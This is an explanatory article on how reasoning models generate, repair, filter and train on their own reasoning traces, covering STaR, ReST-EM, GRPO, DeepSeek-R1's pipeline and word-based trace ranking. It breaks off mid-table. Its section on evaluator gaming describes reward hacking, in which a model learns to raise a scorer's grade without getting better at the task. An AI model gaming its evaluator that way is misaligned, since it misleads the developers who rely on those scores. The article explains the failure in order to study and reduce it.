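# Self-Generated Training Data for Reasoning Models: Repair, Filtering and How the Loops Fail

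## How a model can write, repair and score its own training data

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. It produces the trace one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token partly at random from the likely continuations. A developer who gives the model the same problem a hundred times therefore gets many different traces, and only some of them end in the right answer.

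To improve a model's reasoning, developers train it on examples of good reasoning. People once wrote nearly all such examples, but Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language models now write most of them, with exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. Typically, a model attempts each problem many times, a procedure repairs and scores the attempts, and the developer trains a model, often the same one, on those that pass.

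### The loop

The procedure has four steps.

1. Generate: sample several traces for each problem.
2. Repair: change a failed trace, or restart it partway, so that it reaches a correct solution.
3. Score and filter: grade each trace, and admit it to the training set or throw it out.
4. Train: adjust the model so that it produces more text like the traces that passed.

The developer can then repeat the process with the new model. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of closed loop, in which each round of filtering and correction also shapes what the next model generates. A bad filter can therefore affect later datasets too, unlike in a one-off clean-up.

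Models can write the problems as well as the solutions. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys methods such as seed expansion, in which a model turns a small set of examples into a large corpus. Most of what follows assumes that the problems already exist.

Many pipelines skip repair and use only rejection sampling, which means sampling several traces per problem and training on those that pass a test. Lambert puts the usual number at 10 to 30 samples or more per prompt. If the problems have known answers, the test can be as simple as keeping every trace whose answer matches. A problem that the model solves in 15 of 16 attempts then contributes 15 traces, compared with one for a problem it solves once, so the training set leans towards what the model could already do unless the developer caps the number of traces per problem.

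Repair has the opposite effect, since it recovers traces from problems the model tends to fail. In STaR, a method from 2022, the model sees the right answer and writes a new trace that leads to it. Human annotators also corrected some of the model-written traces used to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025).

### Why developers do not simply pay people

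*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies the scarcity of good reasoning data as the limit on teaching models to reason by example. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) lists 395,285 mathematics samples in one training set, averaging about 6,100 tokens each. That is about 2.4 billion tokens, too many for a team of annotators to write by hand.

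Machine grading is also cheap. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human judgement of which of two answers is better costs a dollar or more, while the same judgement from a capable model costs less than a cent.

DeepSeek's researchers also hypothesised that a model that imitates human working inherits human habits and cannot easily find better ones, so they first trained a version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with no demonstrations. It reasoned well, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. They therefore began training the released version, DeepSeek-R1, with several thousand examples in a more conversational style. This reintroduced human preferences, though with far less human input than a fully human-written dataset would need.

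### Where the grade comes from

A scorer grades each trace. It can compare the answer with a known one, apply a rule to the text, take a vote among samples, or use a language model as a judge. The main difference between pipelines is how independent the scorer is of the model being trained.

One model can fill every role in producing its own training data. It writes the reasoning traces, then either grades them, for instance from 1 to 10, or treats the most common answer among its samples as correct (majority voting). An answer chosen by majority voting is called a pseudo-label because nobody has checked it. These methods can be used on problems without known solutions. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that models must eventually train on such problems if they are to surpass people.

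Alternatively, a stronger model can do part of the work. It can write traces for a weaker model to imitate (distillation), or repair and grade what the weaker model wrote. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mind the Gap* that a developer whose own model is already at the frontier has no stronger model to use.

The remaining arrangement relies on an outside check, either a known answer to a mathematics problem or a set of test cases for a program. The check applies a fixed rule and requires no judgment. Liu and colleagues note that it works only where a reference answer or a specification exists, and that it usually grades the end of a trace but not the steps.

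Real pipelines combine these methods. To build its main set of reasoning traces, DeepSeek-AI sampled several responses per problem from a partly trained DeepSeek-R1 and checked answers by rule where a rule could decide. For some of the rest, an earlier company model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the answers against a reference answer. A text filter removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 samples remained. DeepSeek-V3 was comparing each answer with a reference answer that neither model had produced, which is much easier than deciding unaided whether a solution is right.

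The scorer's independence matters because, if the model in training also does the grading, each round changes the grading standard along with the work. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) traces success with synthetic data to hard, checkable signals or, where the task has none, to a reference that stays fixed while the model in training changes. A single model in all roles has no fixed reference unless the developer freezes a copy of it to do the grading.

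### Two ways to train on the result

The simpler way is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to imitate a set of example texts. The developer adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to each token in the traces that passed the filter. Failed traces are not used, and a trace that barely passed counts as much as an excellent one.

Reinforcement learning uses the failures as well. The method that recurs in this field is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. For each problem the model writes a group of traces, and each trace i receives a reward rᵢ, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then computes how far each trace stands above or below its group:

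Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

This number is the advantage. Training makes traces with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. DeepSeek-AI used groups of 16. If 4 of the 16 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right trace gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, it gets about +3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem in that round.

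The reward is relative, so a mediocre trace scores well if the others in its group are worse. Every token in a trace receives the same advantage, as Lambert explains, so a false step in a trace with the right answer is reinforced as much as the sound steps.

GRPO also limits how much the model changes. It caps the credit for moving a trace's probability far in one update, and it subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the model being trained. GRPO measures this distance with the KL divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which is zero when the probability distributions P and Q are identical and grows as P puts more weight on outcomes that Q makes unlikely.

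### A thousand traces

To see what a filter can and cannot do, suppose a model writes 1,000 traces. Of these, 600 reach the right answer by sound reasoning, 300 reach a wrong answer, and 100 reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. These last 100 are lucky guesses, in which two errors cancel or the model skips the hard step and happens to be right.

A perfect answer check keeps 700 of the 1,000 traces, and 100 of those, or 14%, are lucky guesses with flawed reasoning. This improves on the unfiltered set, in which 40% of traces are flawed or wrong. Generating more data in the same proportions does not lower the 14%. With 10,000 traces, the check keeps 7,000, and 1,000 of those are flawed.

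Scorers also make mistakes. A scorer's false-positive rate is the share of wrong or empty solutions it accepts. If the scorer still accepts every right answer but also accepts some of the 300 wrong ones, the training set changes as follows.

| Wrong answers accepted | Traces kept | Flawed or wrong among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 700 | 100 (14%) |
| 10% | 730 | 130 (18%) |
| 30% | 790 | 190 (24%) |
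| 100% | 1,000 | 400 (40%) |

A false-positive rate of 10% looks tolerable here because the model is usually right. If only 100 of 1,000 traces are right on a harder set of problems, and for simplicity all 100 are sound, the same scorer accepts those 100 and 90 of the 900 bad ones, so 47% of the training set is wrong. The share is higher because the model is wrong more often on hard problems, which are the ones from which a developer most wants new data.

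A judge that reads the steps can produce cleaner data than an answer check, but only if it rejects enough of the bad traces. Of the original 1,000 traces, it should reject 400, including the lucky guesses. If it accepts 90% of the sound traces and 10% of the bad ones, it keeps 580 traces, of which 40 (7%) are bad, and loses 60 sound ones. If it accepts 22.5% of the bad traces instead, it keeps 630, of which 90 (14%) are bad. That is the same share as with the answer check, so the developer has paid for a judge and has a smaller dataset that is no cleaner.

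Suppose a repair step brings 150 of the 300 failures to the right answer, but in 50 of those cases it distorts the reasoning to fit the answer. The answer check now keeps 850 traces instead of 700, and the flawed share rises from 14% (100 traces) to 18% (150 traces). The larger set covers more hard problems, but the answer check cannot detect the increase in flawed traces.

### When a model's own grades can help

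It may seem odd that a model could improve by marking its own work. The usual explanation is that recognising a good solution is often easier than producing one. Song and colleagues turn this into a quantity, the generation-verification gap. Let J(f) be the average quality of what model f generates, and let g be the model that scores. Then

gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering or reweighting by g's scores) − J(f)

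For self-scoring, f and g are the same model. If we measure quality in the example above as the share of right answers, it is 70% before filtering. The scorer that accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones raises it to 96%, a gap of 26 points. A scorer that accepts half of the answers at random keeps about 350 right answers and 150 wrong ones, so the share stays at 70% and the gap is zero. For an accept-or-reject scorer on a single pool of traces, the gap is positive exactly when the scorer accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

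Self-scoring can therefore help only if the gap is positive. After training, the new model improves by at least the gap minus whatever it loses by imitating the filtered traces imperfectly. Song and colleagues prefer the gap to a before-and-after comparison because fine-tuning can raise a benchmark score merely by teaching the model the expected answer format.

The condition can fail. In their measurements, the gap was zero or negative for small models under nearly every scoring method, even though those models solved some of the problems. In larger models it was often positive, but it shrank to about zero within a few rounds of self-training. Even a positive gap does not guarantee that the filter removes lucky guesses. When quality means a right final answer, the perfect answer check in the example has a gap of 30 points, the largest possible, but leaves all 100 lucky guesses in the set.

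Training on its own output gives the model no new facts, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that it improves access to what the model already had. They call the process sharpening, in which training concentrates the model's samples on the responses that its own score already favoured. In their simplest case, the score is the probability that the model assigns to a whole response. That probability is easy to compute for a given response, but finding the response with the highest probability can be intractable, because the model builds text token by token and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Generating many samples and training on the most likely one makes the model more likely to produce that response in a single attempt. Their analysis shows that the fine-tuning version of this method works only if the original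 model already assigns a reasonable share of its probability to good responses.

Pass@k is a common measure that helps to tell sharpening from new ability. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled traces reaches the right answer, so pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt. If a model solves a problem once in twenty tries before training and every time afterwards, it has a much higher pass@1 but almost the same pass@100.

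### Evaluator gaming and drift

These loops have two common failures. One is evaluator gaming, in which the model learns to raise its score without improving at the task. Many papers call this reward hacking.

The table above doesn't show how this failure starts, because it treats the false-positive rate as constant. The 30 wrong traces accepted by a scorer with a 10% false-positive rate are unlikely to be a random sample of the wrong traces. They may be longer, more confident in tone, or laid out like a proof. Training on them makes those features more common, so a larger share of the next round's wrong traces pass, and the false-positive rate rises even though the scorer hasn't changed. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. Here, as Lambert stresses, the model does get better at what the scorer measures, but that measure doesn't fully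 match the goal.

To reduce the risk of reward hacking, DeepSeek-AI used rules instead of learned scorers in its reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and logic. It had no such rules for general conversation, so it used a learned scorer of human preferences there, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it had found that longer training with the scorer could lead to reward hacking.

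Drift is the movement of a model's outputs away from its starting distribution over rounds of training on its own data. Training is meant to cause some movement, but drift becomes a failure when the model loses variety or skills that nobody meant to remove. In the extreme case, called model collapse, quality and variety decline progressively as models train on model output. Drift can happen even when the scorer makes no mistakes. If an answer check correctly accepts fifteen traces from an easy problem and one from a hard problem, training on them will shift the model a little further toward easy problems every round.

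The KL penalty in GRPO limits how far the model drifts from a reference model, so its effect depends on the reference. DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. This limits drift from a recent version, but total drift from the starting model can keep growing.

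## STaR: keeping correct reasoning and rewriting failures from the answer

The loop of generating, repairing, filtering and training took shape in STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had thousands of problems with known answers but almost no written reasoning to go with them, so they had a language model write the reasoning and used the known answers to decide what to keep. The idea came from expert iteration, a reinforcement learning method in which a fast "apprentice" learns to imitate a slower, stronger "expert". In STaR, the answer check replaces the expert.

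### How STaR works

Each round has four steps.

1. The researchers put about ten worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, some reasoning and an answer. The model then writes one trace and one answer for every training problem.
2. They keep the traces that end in the right answer.
3. For each problem the model failed, they add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and ask for the reasoning again. They keep the new trace if it reaches that answer. They call this step rationalization.
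4. They delete the hints and fine-tune the original model on both sets of traces. The fine-tuned model writes the traces for the next round.

Without rationalization, the model gets no training signal from problems it fails, so the training set stops growing once the model stops solving new ones. Deleting the hint matters too, because the model then trains as if it had found the reasoning unaided.

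Zelikman and colleagues restarted fine-tuning from the original model every round to avoid overfitting. If they had kept training the latest model, its weights would have accumulated updates from every round on the same few thousand problems, including updates from bad early traces. With a restart, an early trace can affect the final model only through the data that later models generate. This limits drift but doesn't prevent it, since the latest model still generates the next training set.

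### What rationalization added

The researchers used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on three tasks. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, with five options each. GSM8K has school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps. The third task was adding two numbers of up to five digits.

| GPT-J, trained how | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
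| Not trained, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the full method came close to the 73.0% accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. Rationalization raised the share of training problems with a usable trace from 69.7% to 86.7%. About half of that increase came from rationalized traces, and the other half from problems the model now solved without a hint.

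The GSM8K result is much weaker evidence for rationalization. The 0.6-point difference is about eight test questions, rationalization supplied traces for only 0.5% of the training problems, and the run that used it ran for ten more rounds.

Rationalization mainly made learning faster. One round with it raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. Without it, the model had to get good at sums of one length before it improved on the next. After 16 rounds, the full method reached 89.5% accuracy overall, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without reasoning.

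### Reasoning composed backwards

In an ordinary attempt, the model samples its reasoning r from p(r | x), where x is the problem. In rationalization, the model is also given the right answer y, so it samples from p(r | x, y). Zelikman and colleagues argue that this can be a better way to find good reasoning, much as a person who already knows a result may find it easier to work out why it holds.

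But the hint also weakens the filter. Checking the answer helps us judge a trace because a model that reasons badly will often get the answer wrong. A model that has seen the answer can simply copy it, regardless of its reasoning. This happened in runs where the researchers included hints during training so that the model wouldn't lose the ability to use them. One question asked where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model reasoned that people wait for flights at airports, but then gave the hinted answer, "train station", so the trace passed the check. Later methods such as SPLICE have a second model guide the repair instead.

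Bad reasoning can also pass the filter without a hint if guessing often succeeds. Suppose a model solves 40% of the problems and guesses at random on the rest. With five options, a fifth of the guesses are right, so the filter keeps traces for 52% of the problems, and 23% of those traces are lucky guesses. With two options, it keeps traces for 70%, and 43% of those are lucky guesses. On CommonsenseQA, simple tricks such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question get about 30% right without any reasoning. When the task is adding numbers, by contrast, an error in the working almost always produces a wrong total.

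The researchers found several kinds of bad reasoning behind right answers on CommonsenseQA. Some traces only restated the question. Others made true but irrelevant remarks. For example, when asked where a small dog would bark at a squirrel that had run home, the model noted that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded "tree". In a small study, crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank STaR's explanations above those of the untrained model than below them. They also preferred STaR's explanations to human-written ones, but the human set included entries such as "The only answer that makes sense", and the researchers did not conclude that STaR's explanations were human-level.

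An alternative to rationalization is to take more samples at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. Zelikman and colleagues found that temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 made results worse, because more traces reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. On sums, the model's working gradually became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

The STaR paper lists two limits on the method. First, the starting model must already do better than chance, and the method failed with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition. Second, tasks where chance performance is high, such as yes-or-no questions, produce many poor traces, and the paper describes filtering them out as an open problem. It does not measure how much these traces harm the trained model, but later experiments did.

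### ReST-EM: more samples and no hints

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tried rationalization in preliminary experiments and found that it substantially increased the number of solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning. Their method, ReST-EM, leaves it out and relies on sampling. Their models wrote 32 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 64 to each problem in APPS, a set of programming problems. They kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training set.

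They used a temperature of 0.7, which had damaged STaR. It probably did less harm here because their PaLM 2 models were much stronger than GPT-J, so a larger share of their right answers came from sound reasoning. Guessing was also less likely to produce a right answer, since a program has to pass its tests and MATH problems are rarely multiple choice.

The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Let y now be a whole response, p_θ(y | x) the probability that a model with parameters θ gives it, and r(x, y) the reward, 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong. The aim is to raise the model's chance of success:

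P(success | x) = Σ_y p_θ(y | x) r(x, y)

There are far too many possible responses to add up, so the method works with a lower bound. For any distribution q over responses,

log P(success | x) ≥ E_q[log r(x, y)] − D(q‖p_θ)

where E_q is the average under q and D is the KL divergence. Each round t improves the bound in two steps:

- Expectation: choose q(y | x) proportional to r(x, y) · p_θₜ(y | x).
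- Maximisation: choose the new θ to maximise the average of r(x, y) · log p_θ(y | x) over responses sampled from the old model.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the expectation step discards the wrong responses, and the maximisation step fine-tunes on the rest. After the expectation step, q covers only right responses, so the first term of the bound is log 1 = 0. If the model is right 70% of the time, the divergence is log(1/0.7), so the bound equals log 0.7, the log of the model's success rate. Any increase in the bound from there must therefore raise the success rate.

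If both steps are exact, the bound never falls from one round to the next. This guarantee applies only to the reward on the training problems. A lucky guess has r = 1 and gets the same weight as a sound solution. In practice, fine-tuning only approximates the maximisation step, and the cap of 10 solutions changes the weights in the formula.

ReST-EM improved test accuracy on MATH by 5.94 points for the smaller PaLM 2-S and 6.34 points for the larger PaLM 2-L. PaLM 2-L reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions per problem, so repeating the loop helped more than generating extra solutions in one round. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and test accuracy fell in the second while training accuracy kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting, since they had only 2,342 training problems from APPS, compared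 with 7,500 from MATH.

They also tested STaR's restart from the base model. Restarting gave results similar to continuing from the latest model on APPS, but much better results on HumanEval, a programming benchmark not used in training. A model can therefore overfit to one task without any sign of it in its scores on that task.

Another experiment compared training on human-written and model-written solutions to the same 5,000 or so MATH problems, with one solution per problem. The model's solutions worked better. The researchers suggested that the model learned from them more easily because they were closer to what it would naturally write.

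### Think, Prune, Train: continuing from the latest model

*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) drops both rationalization and the restart. In each round, the latest model writes 10 solutions per problem, the researchers remove the wrong ones, and they train that same model on a random selection of the rest, with only one solution per problem. Each new dataset fully replaces the last and is the same size (2,000 traces for GSM8K), so any improvement after the first round can't come from having more data.

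Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, scored as follows on GSM8K.

| Rounds of training | pass@1 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.9% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 83.0% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 83.0% |
| 3 | 56.9% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 57.6% | 83.2% |

After the first round, the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve within twenty attempts but solved almost no new ones, as we would expect from sharpening. Costello and colleagues saw less variety in the outputs and described it as a possible form of mode collapse, in which a model settles on a narrow set of likely responses. They considered this acceptable in mathematics and programming, where correctness matters more than variety.

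Training on 2,000 unfiltered traces raised pass@1 to 45.1% but lowered pass@20 to 71.6%. Some of the gain in pass@1 probably came from learning the answer format, since the test required an exact match, including formatting. The filter accounts for the other 7.4 of the 10.6 points the model gained in the first round.

The gains on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, are too small to support strong conclusions. Over four rounds, Gemma-2-2B's pass@1 rose from 0.90% to 1.14% on 140 problems. The number it solved within fifty attempts rose from 8 to 13, then fell to 11. The researchers tested only on the two benchmarks that supplied the training problems, so they could not have detected the loss on other tasks that Singh and colleagues found when they skipped the restart.

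### The rejection-sampling stage of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-AI used the loop at a much larger scale. Whereas STaR rewrites failed traces so that they reach the right answer, DeepSeek rewrote successful ones to make them readable.

The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), describes how the developers made the several thousand examples that started DeepSeek-R1's training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote multiple traces per problem at a temperature of 1.0, and the developers kept those with a right answer and a readable format. They compared mathematical answers with SymPy, an algebra program that can recognise when different-looking expressions are equal. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, using theirs as examples, and people checked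 the results. DeepSeek-V3 also translated mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question.

For the main training set, which they built by rejection sampling, the developers give the number of responses per problem only as "multiple". A problem that the model never solved contributed nothing, which is the gap that STaR had filled with rationalization. With the samples for general tasks, the set had this composition:

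| Domain | Samples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses that no rule could check. Its prompt called for an analysis and then a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". A response was correct if its reasoning and conclusion both agreed with the reference answer and it had no errors or omissions, and incorrect if it had major errors in key steps or in the conclusion. A response with the right conclusion and a minor slip in its reasoning fits neither definition, so the judge had no guidance for such cases. If the reference contained only a final answer, the judge also had no reference reasoning to compare with.

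Scoring programs requires good tests, but the original tests for many competition problems were not public. The developers had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generated test cases. They used correct human submissions to find and remove faulty tests, then selected tests that caught submissions known to be wrong. This reduces the scorer's false-positive rate without relying on the judgement of the model being trained.

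The readability filters did not test whether the reasoning was sound. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that one step to improve readability, rewarding the model during reinforcement learning for the proportion of words in the target language, slightly reduced performance.

The model could still guess some answers correctly, because all 22,000 science questions in the reinforcement learning data were multiple-choice, with four to eight options. The developers left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

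### What reports from 2026 describe

Other companies soon copied the recipe. Lambert names Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (July 2026), a report on a model that processes images and text for agents in the physical world, describes a close variant. Its developers drew four traces per query from a model trained with reinforcement learning, filtered them, partly by having a language model check for coherence and repetition, and kept about a million. They then went back to the pretraining checkpoint and trained it on those traces, as STaR does.

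Filters on the form of a trace are common. *Falcon-H1R* (January 2026) described removing examples with empty reasoning, mathematics solutions without a boxed final answer, and code with syntax errors. A boxed wrong answer would pass these rules. *Step 3.5 Flash* (February 2026) described rules against endless repetition and a separate model that detected unnatural language mixing. Its filtered dataset had 871,000 samples and 7.23 billion tokens, or about 8,300 tokens per sample, compared with about 5,400 for DeepSeek-R1.

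*GLM-5* (February 2026) describes a way to train on traces that contain mistakes. For coding and agent tasks, the developers kept the faulty segments in the text but excluded them from the training loss, so the model learns to write the correction that follows a mistake without being trained to make the mistake. This requires knowing which segments are wrong, which can't be determined by checking the final answer. For mathematics and science, they kept only problems that were challenging for their previous model, GLM-4.7, which counters the bias towards easy problems.

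The filter's effect depends on which model wrote the traces. In February 2026, *daVinci-Agency* reported training GLM-4.6, an earlier model in the same family, on its own attempts at long agent tasks. Its average score on five benchmarks was 0.405 before training. Training on 1,181 unfiltered examples lowered it to 0.205, while training on the same number of filtered examples raised it to 0.421. The filter prevented a large loss, but the gain over the original model was only 0.016.

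Rejection sampling can also matter less for stronger models. In October, *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested skipping this stage and training directly on pairs of better and worse responses. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 42.8% with rejection sampling and 37.1% without it. A 27-billion-parameter model, which started at 79.0%, scored 79.6% with it and 78.8% without it.

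*K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open-source models, describes a fine-tuning phase that dropped the correctness filter and used every available trajectory, right or wrong. Other developers' models, mainly DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, had generated the data. This is consistent with the GLM-4.6 result, because a stronger model's failed attempt may still contain many steps worth imitating, while training on a model's own failures mostly reinforces what it already does.

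DeepSeek has since changed its own pipeline. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from June, describes training specialist models with fine-tuning and then GRPO. On-policy distillation replaces the later stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. In this method the student model writes the traces and a teacher model grades every token. *GLM-5* gives a formula for a version of it, in which the advantage of a token is

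A = log(teacher's probability of the token / student's probability of the token)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.4, the advantage is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. Unlike an answer check, this method grades individual steps, but the student also learns the mistakes the teacher tends to make.

For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* describes using the model in training to grade responses against written criteria. Reinforcement learning improves the model's grading along with its writing. The developers report robust scoring with few human annotations. But because this scorer changes during training along with the model's writing, it is less independent than DeepSeek-V3, which stayed fixed while it judged DeepSeek-R1's answers.

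## Ranking traces by hedging words, length and repetition

An answer check often leaves a developer with several correct traces for the same problem and no reason to prefer one. The easiest way to choose is to look at which words a trace contains, how long it is and how often it repeats itself. These rules need no judge or reference solution, but researchers disagree about which traces the rules should select. One well-known dataset favours traces with words such as "perhaps", while a later study got better results by discarding the traces that used such words most.

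### LIMO's 800 examples

In *LIMO* (short for "less is more"), Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued that a few hundred examples are enough to teach a model to reason at length, provided it had already learned the necessary mathematics in pretraining.

They began with tens of millions of problems and removed every one that a small mathematics model solved within four attempts. A stronger model then tried each remaining problem 32 times, and they kept only the 2,125 problems it solved one to three times.

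Three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, generated several solutions to each problem. The researchers read the solutions together, decided what the good ones had in common, and turned their conclusions into a score.

| Quality they wanted | What they counted | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborate reasoning | Length of the solution | 30% |
| Self-verification | Words such as "check" and "verify" | 20% |
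| Exploration | Words such as "perhaps" and "might" | 25% |
| Suitable level of detail | Connectives such as "therefore" and "since" | 25% |

They divided the word counts by the length of the text so that long traces would not score highest on every criterion. They then took the highest-scoring solution to each problem, ranked these 2,125 solutions, and kept the top 800.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these 800 traces raised its accuracy from 16.5% to 63.3% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 79.4% to 95.6% on MATH500, a 500-problem test set. When the original model was trained instead on OpenThoughts, a set of 114,000 traces by DeepSeek-R1, it reached 50.2% on AIME 2024 and 80.6% on MATH500.

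To test the score, Ye and colleagues took 500 problems with several correct solutions, sorted the solutions into five levels by score, and trained a model on each level. Accuracy on both benchmarks rose with every level. But the higher levels probably contain longer traces, because length makes up 30% of the score, and since several models wrote the solutions, a level may also contain more solutions from one model than from the others. The experiment supports the score as a whole, but it doesn't show whether hedging words such as "perhaps" improved accuracy.

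Other results in the paper suggest that much of LIMO's success came from its choice of problems. When the researchers trained on 500 AIME problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the model reached 51.5% on AIME 2024, and they attributed 16 points of that to the choice of harder problems alone. When they used the top 2,000 traces instead of the top 800, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 69.6%. The gain is about two problems out of 30, but there is no sign that the lower-ranked traces did harm.

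### Removing the traces that branch most

In April 2026, Li, Xi and colleagues published *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, which compared DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as teachers. They gave both models about 500,000 mathematics problems, kept only the traces with right answers, and trained four base models on each teacher's set. The models trained on gpt-oss traces scored higher on average across five benchmarks, by about 5 points for the three Qwen models and by 21 points for Llama3.1-8B. Neither longer training nor a higher limit on output length closed the gap.

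The researchers had another model label reasoning steps by their function. In DeepSeek-R1's traces, 33.3% of steps proposed a new line of attack, compared with 22.5% for gpt-oss. DeepSeek-R1 followed one proposal with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. DeepSeek-R1 often dropped an idea before working it out. When the researchers deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace and retrained, the models trained on gpt-oss's traces lost much more accuracy than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, and some of the latter improved. This is what we would expect if many of DeepSeek-R1's steps did not help reach the answer.

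The traces averaged more than 200 steps each, so labelling all of them would have cost too much. Li and colleagues used a word count instead. For each DeepSeek-R1 trace they computed

branching share = steps that contain a branching word / all steps

where the branching words include "Perhaps", "Another" and "Alternatively". They removed the traces with the highest shares and retrained the students. As a control, they removed the same number of traces from the other end, where branching words were rarest. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in points, compared with training on the full set.

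| Traces removed | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, longer outputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% with most branching | +0.8 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| 10% with least branching | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 20% with most branching | +2.0 | +1.7 | +3.1 |
| 20% with least branching | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 50% with most branching | +2.2 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| 50% with least branching | −1.2 | −1.2 | −4.4 |

The gains are modest, and the word filter was tried on only two students, but all nine pairs showed a gain. The control also shows that a smaller dataset alone doesn't explain the gains.

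A second filter used no word list at all. For each problem, the researchers compared the number of steps n in the two teachers' traces:

difference ratio = (n of DeepSeek-R1 − n of gpt-oss) / n of DeepSeek-R1

If DeepSeek-R1 took 250 steps and gpt-oss took 100, the ratio is 0.6. Removing the 10% of traces with the highest ratios raised average accuracy by 1.5 to 3.0 points. Two quite different measures of wandering gave similar gains, so the problem was probably the wandering itself, with the hedging words a sign of it.

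### How far the two results conflict

The 2026 study contradicts only one of the four things that LIMO's score rewards, the use of tentative words, which carries a quarter of the weight. "Perhaps" counts in a trace's favor in LIMO and against it in the 2026 study. The study's other findings fit LIMO's score. "Check" and "Thus" were among the words that marked turning points in the traces of gpt-oss, the better teacher, and removing the longest traces made the students worse, as the next part describes.

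LIMO's rule counts expressions of doubt per unit of text, and the branching share counts steps that seem to change the plan. For example, "The total might be even" expresses doubt but keeps the same plan, while "Another approach is induction" changes the plan. LIMO also used its score to choose between solutions to the same problem before ranking them across problems. Li and colleagues instead removed traces across the whole collection, so their filter also changed the mix of problems.

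The student models and the amount of training data also differed. LIMO used 800 examples to get an ordinary chat model to explore and double-check its work. The 2026 study trained its students on hundreds of thousands of long traces, which still contained plenty of exploration after filtering. Hesitant examples may help a model that never reconsiders, but removing some may help when a model has seen too many. This would reconcile the results, but neither study tested it.

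The 2026 study has better evidence than LIMO on whether hesitation itself helps, because its experiment varied branching words directly and had a control. LIMO's experiment varied the whole score at once.

An independent test gives some support to LIMO's score as a whole. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 reasoning models solve 5,000 mathematics problems three times each, which gave 33 traces per problem. They then chose one trace per problem by various rules and trained five base models on the selected traces. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

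| Student | Random trace | Longest trace | Highest word score | Lowest rank-surprisal ratio |
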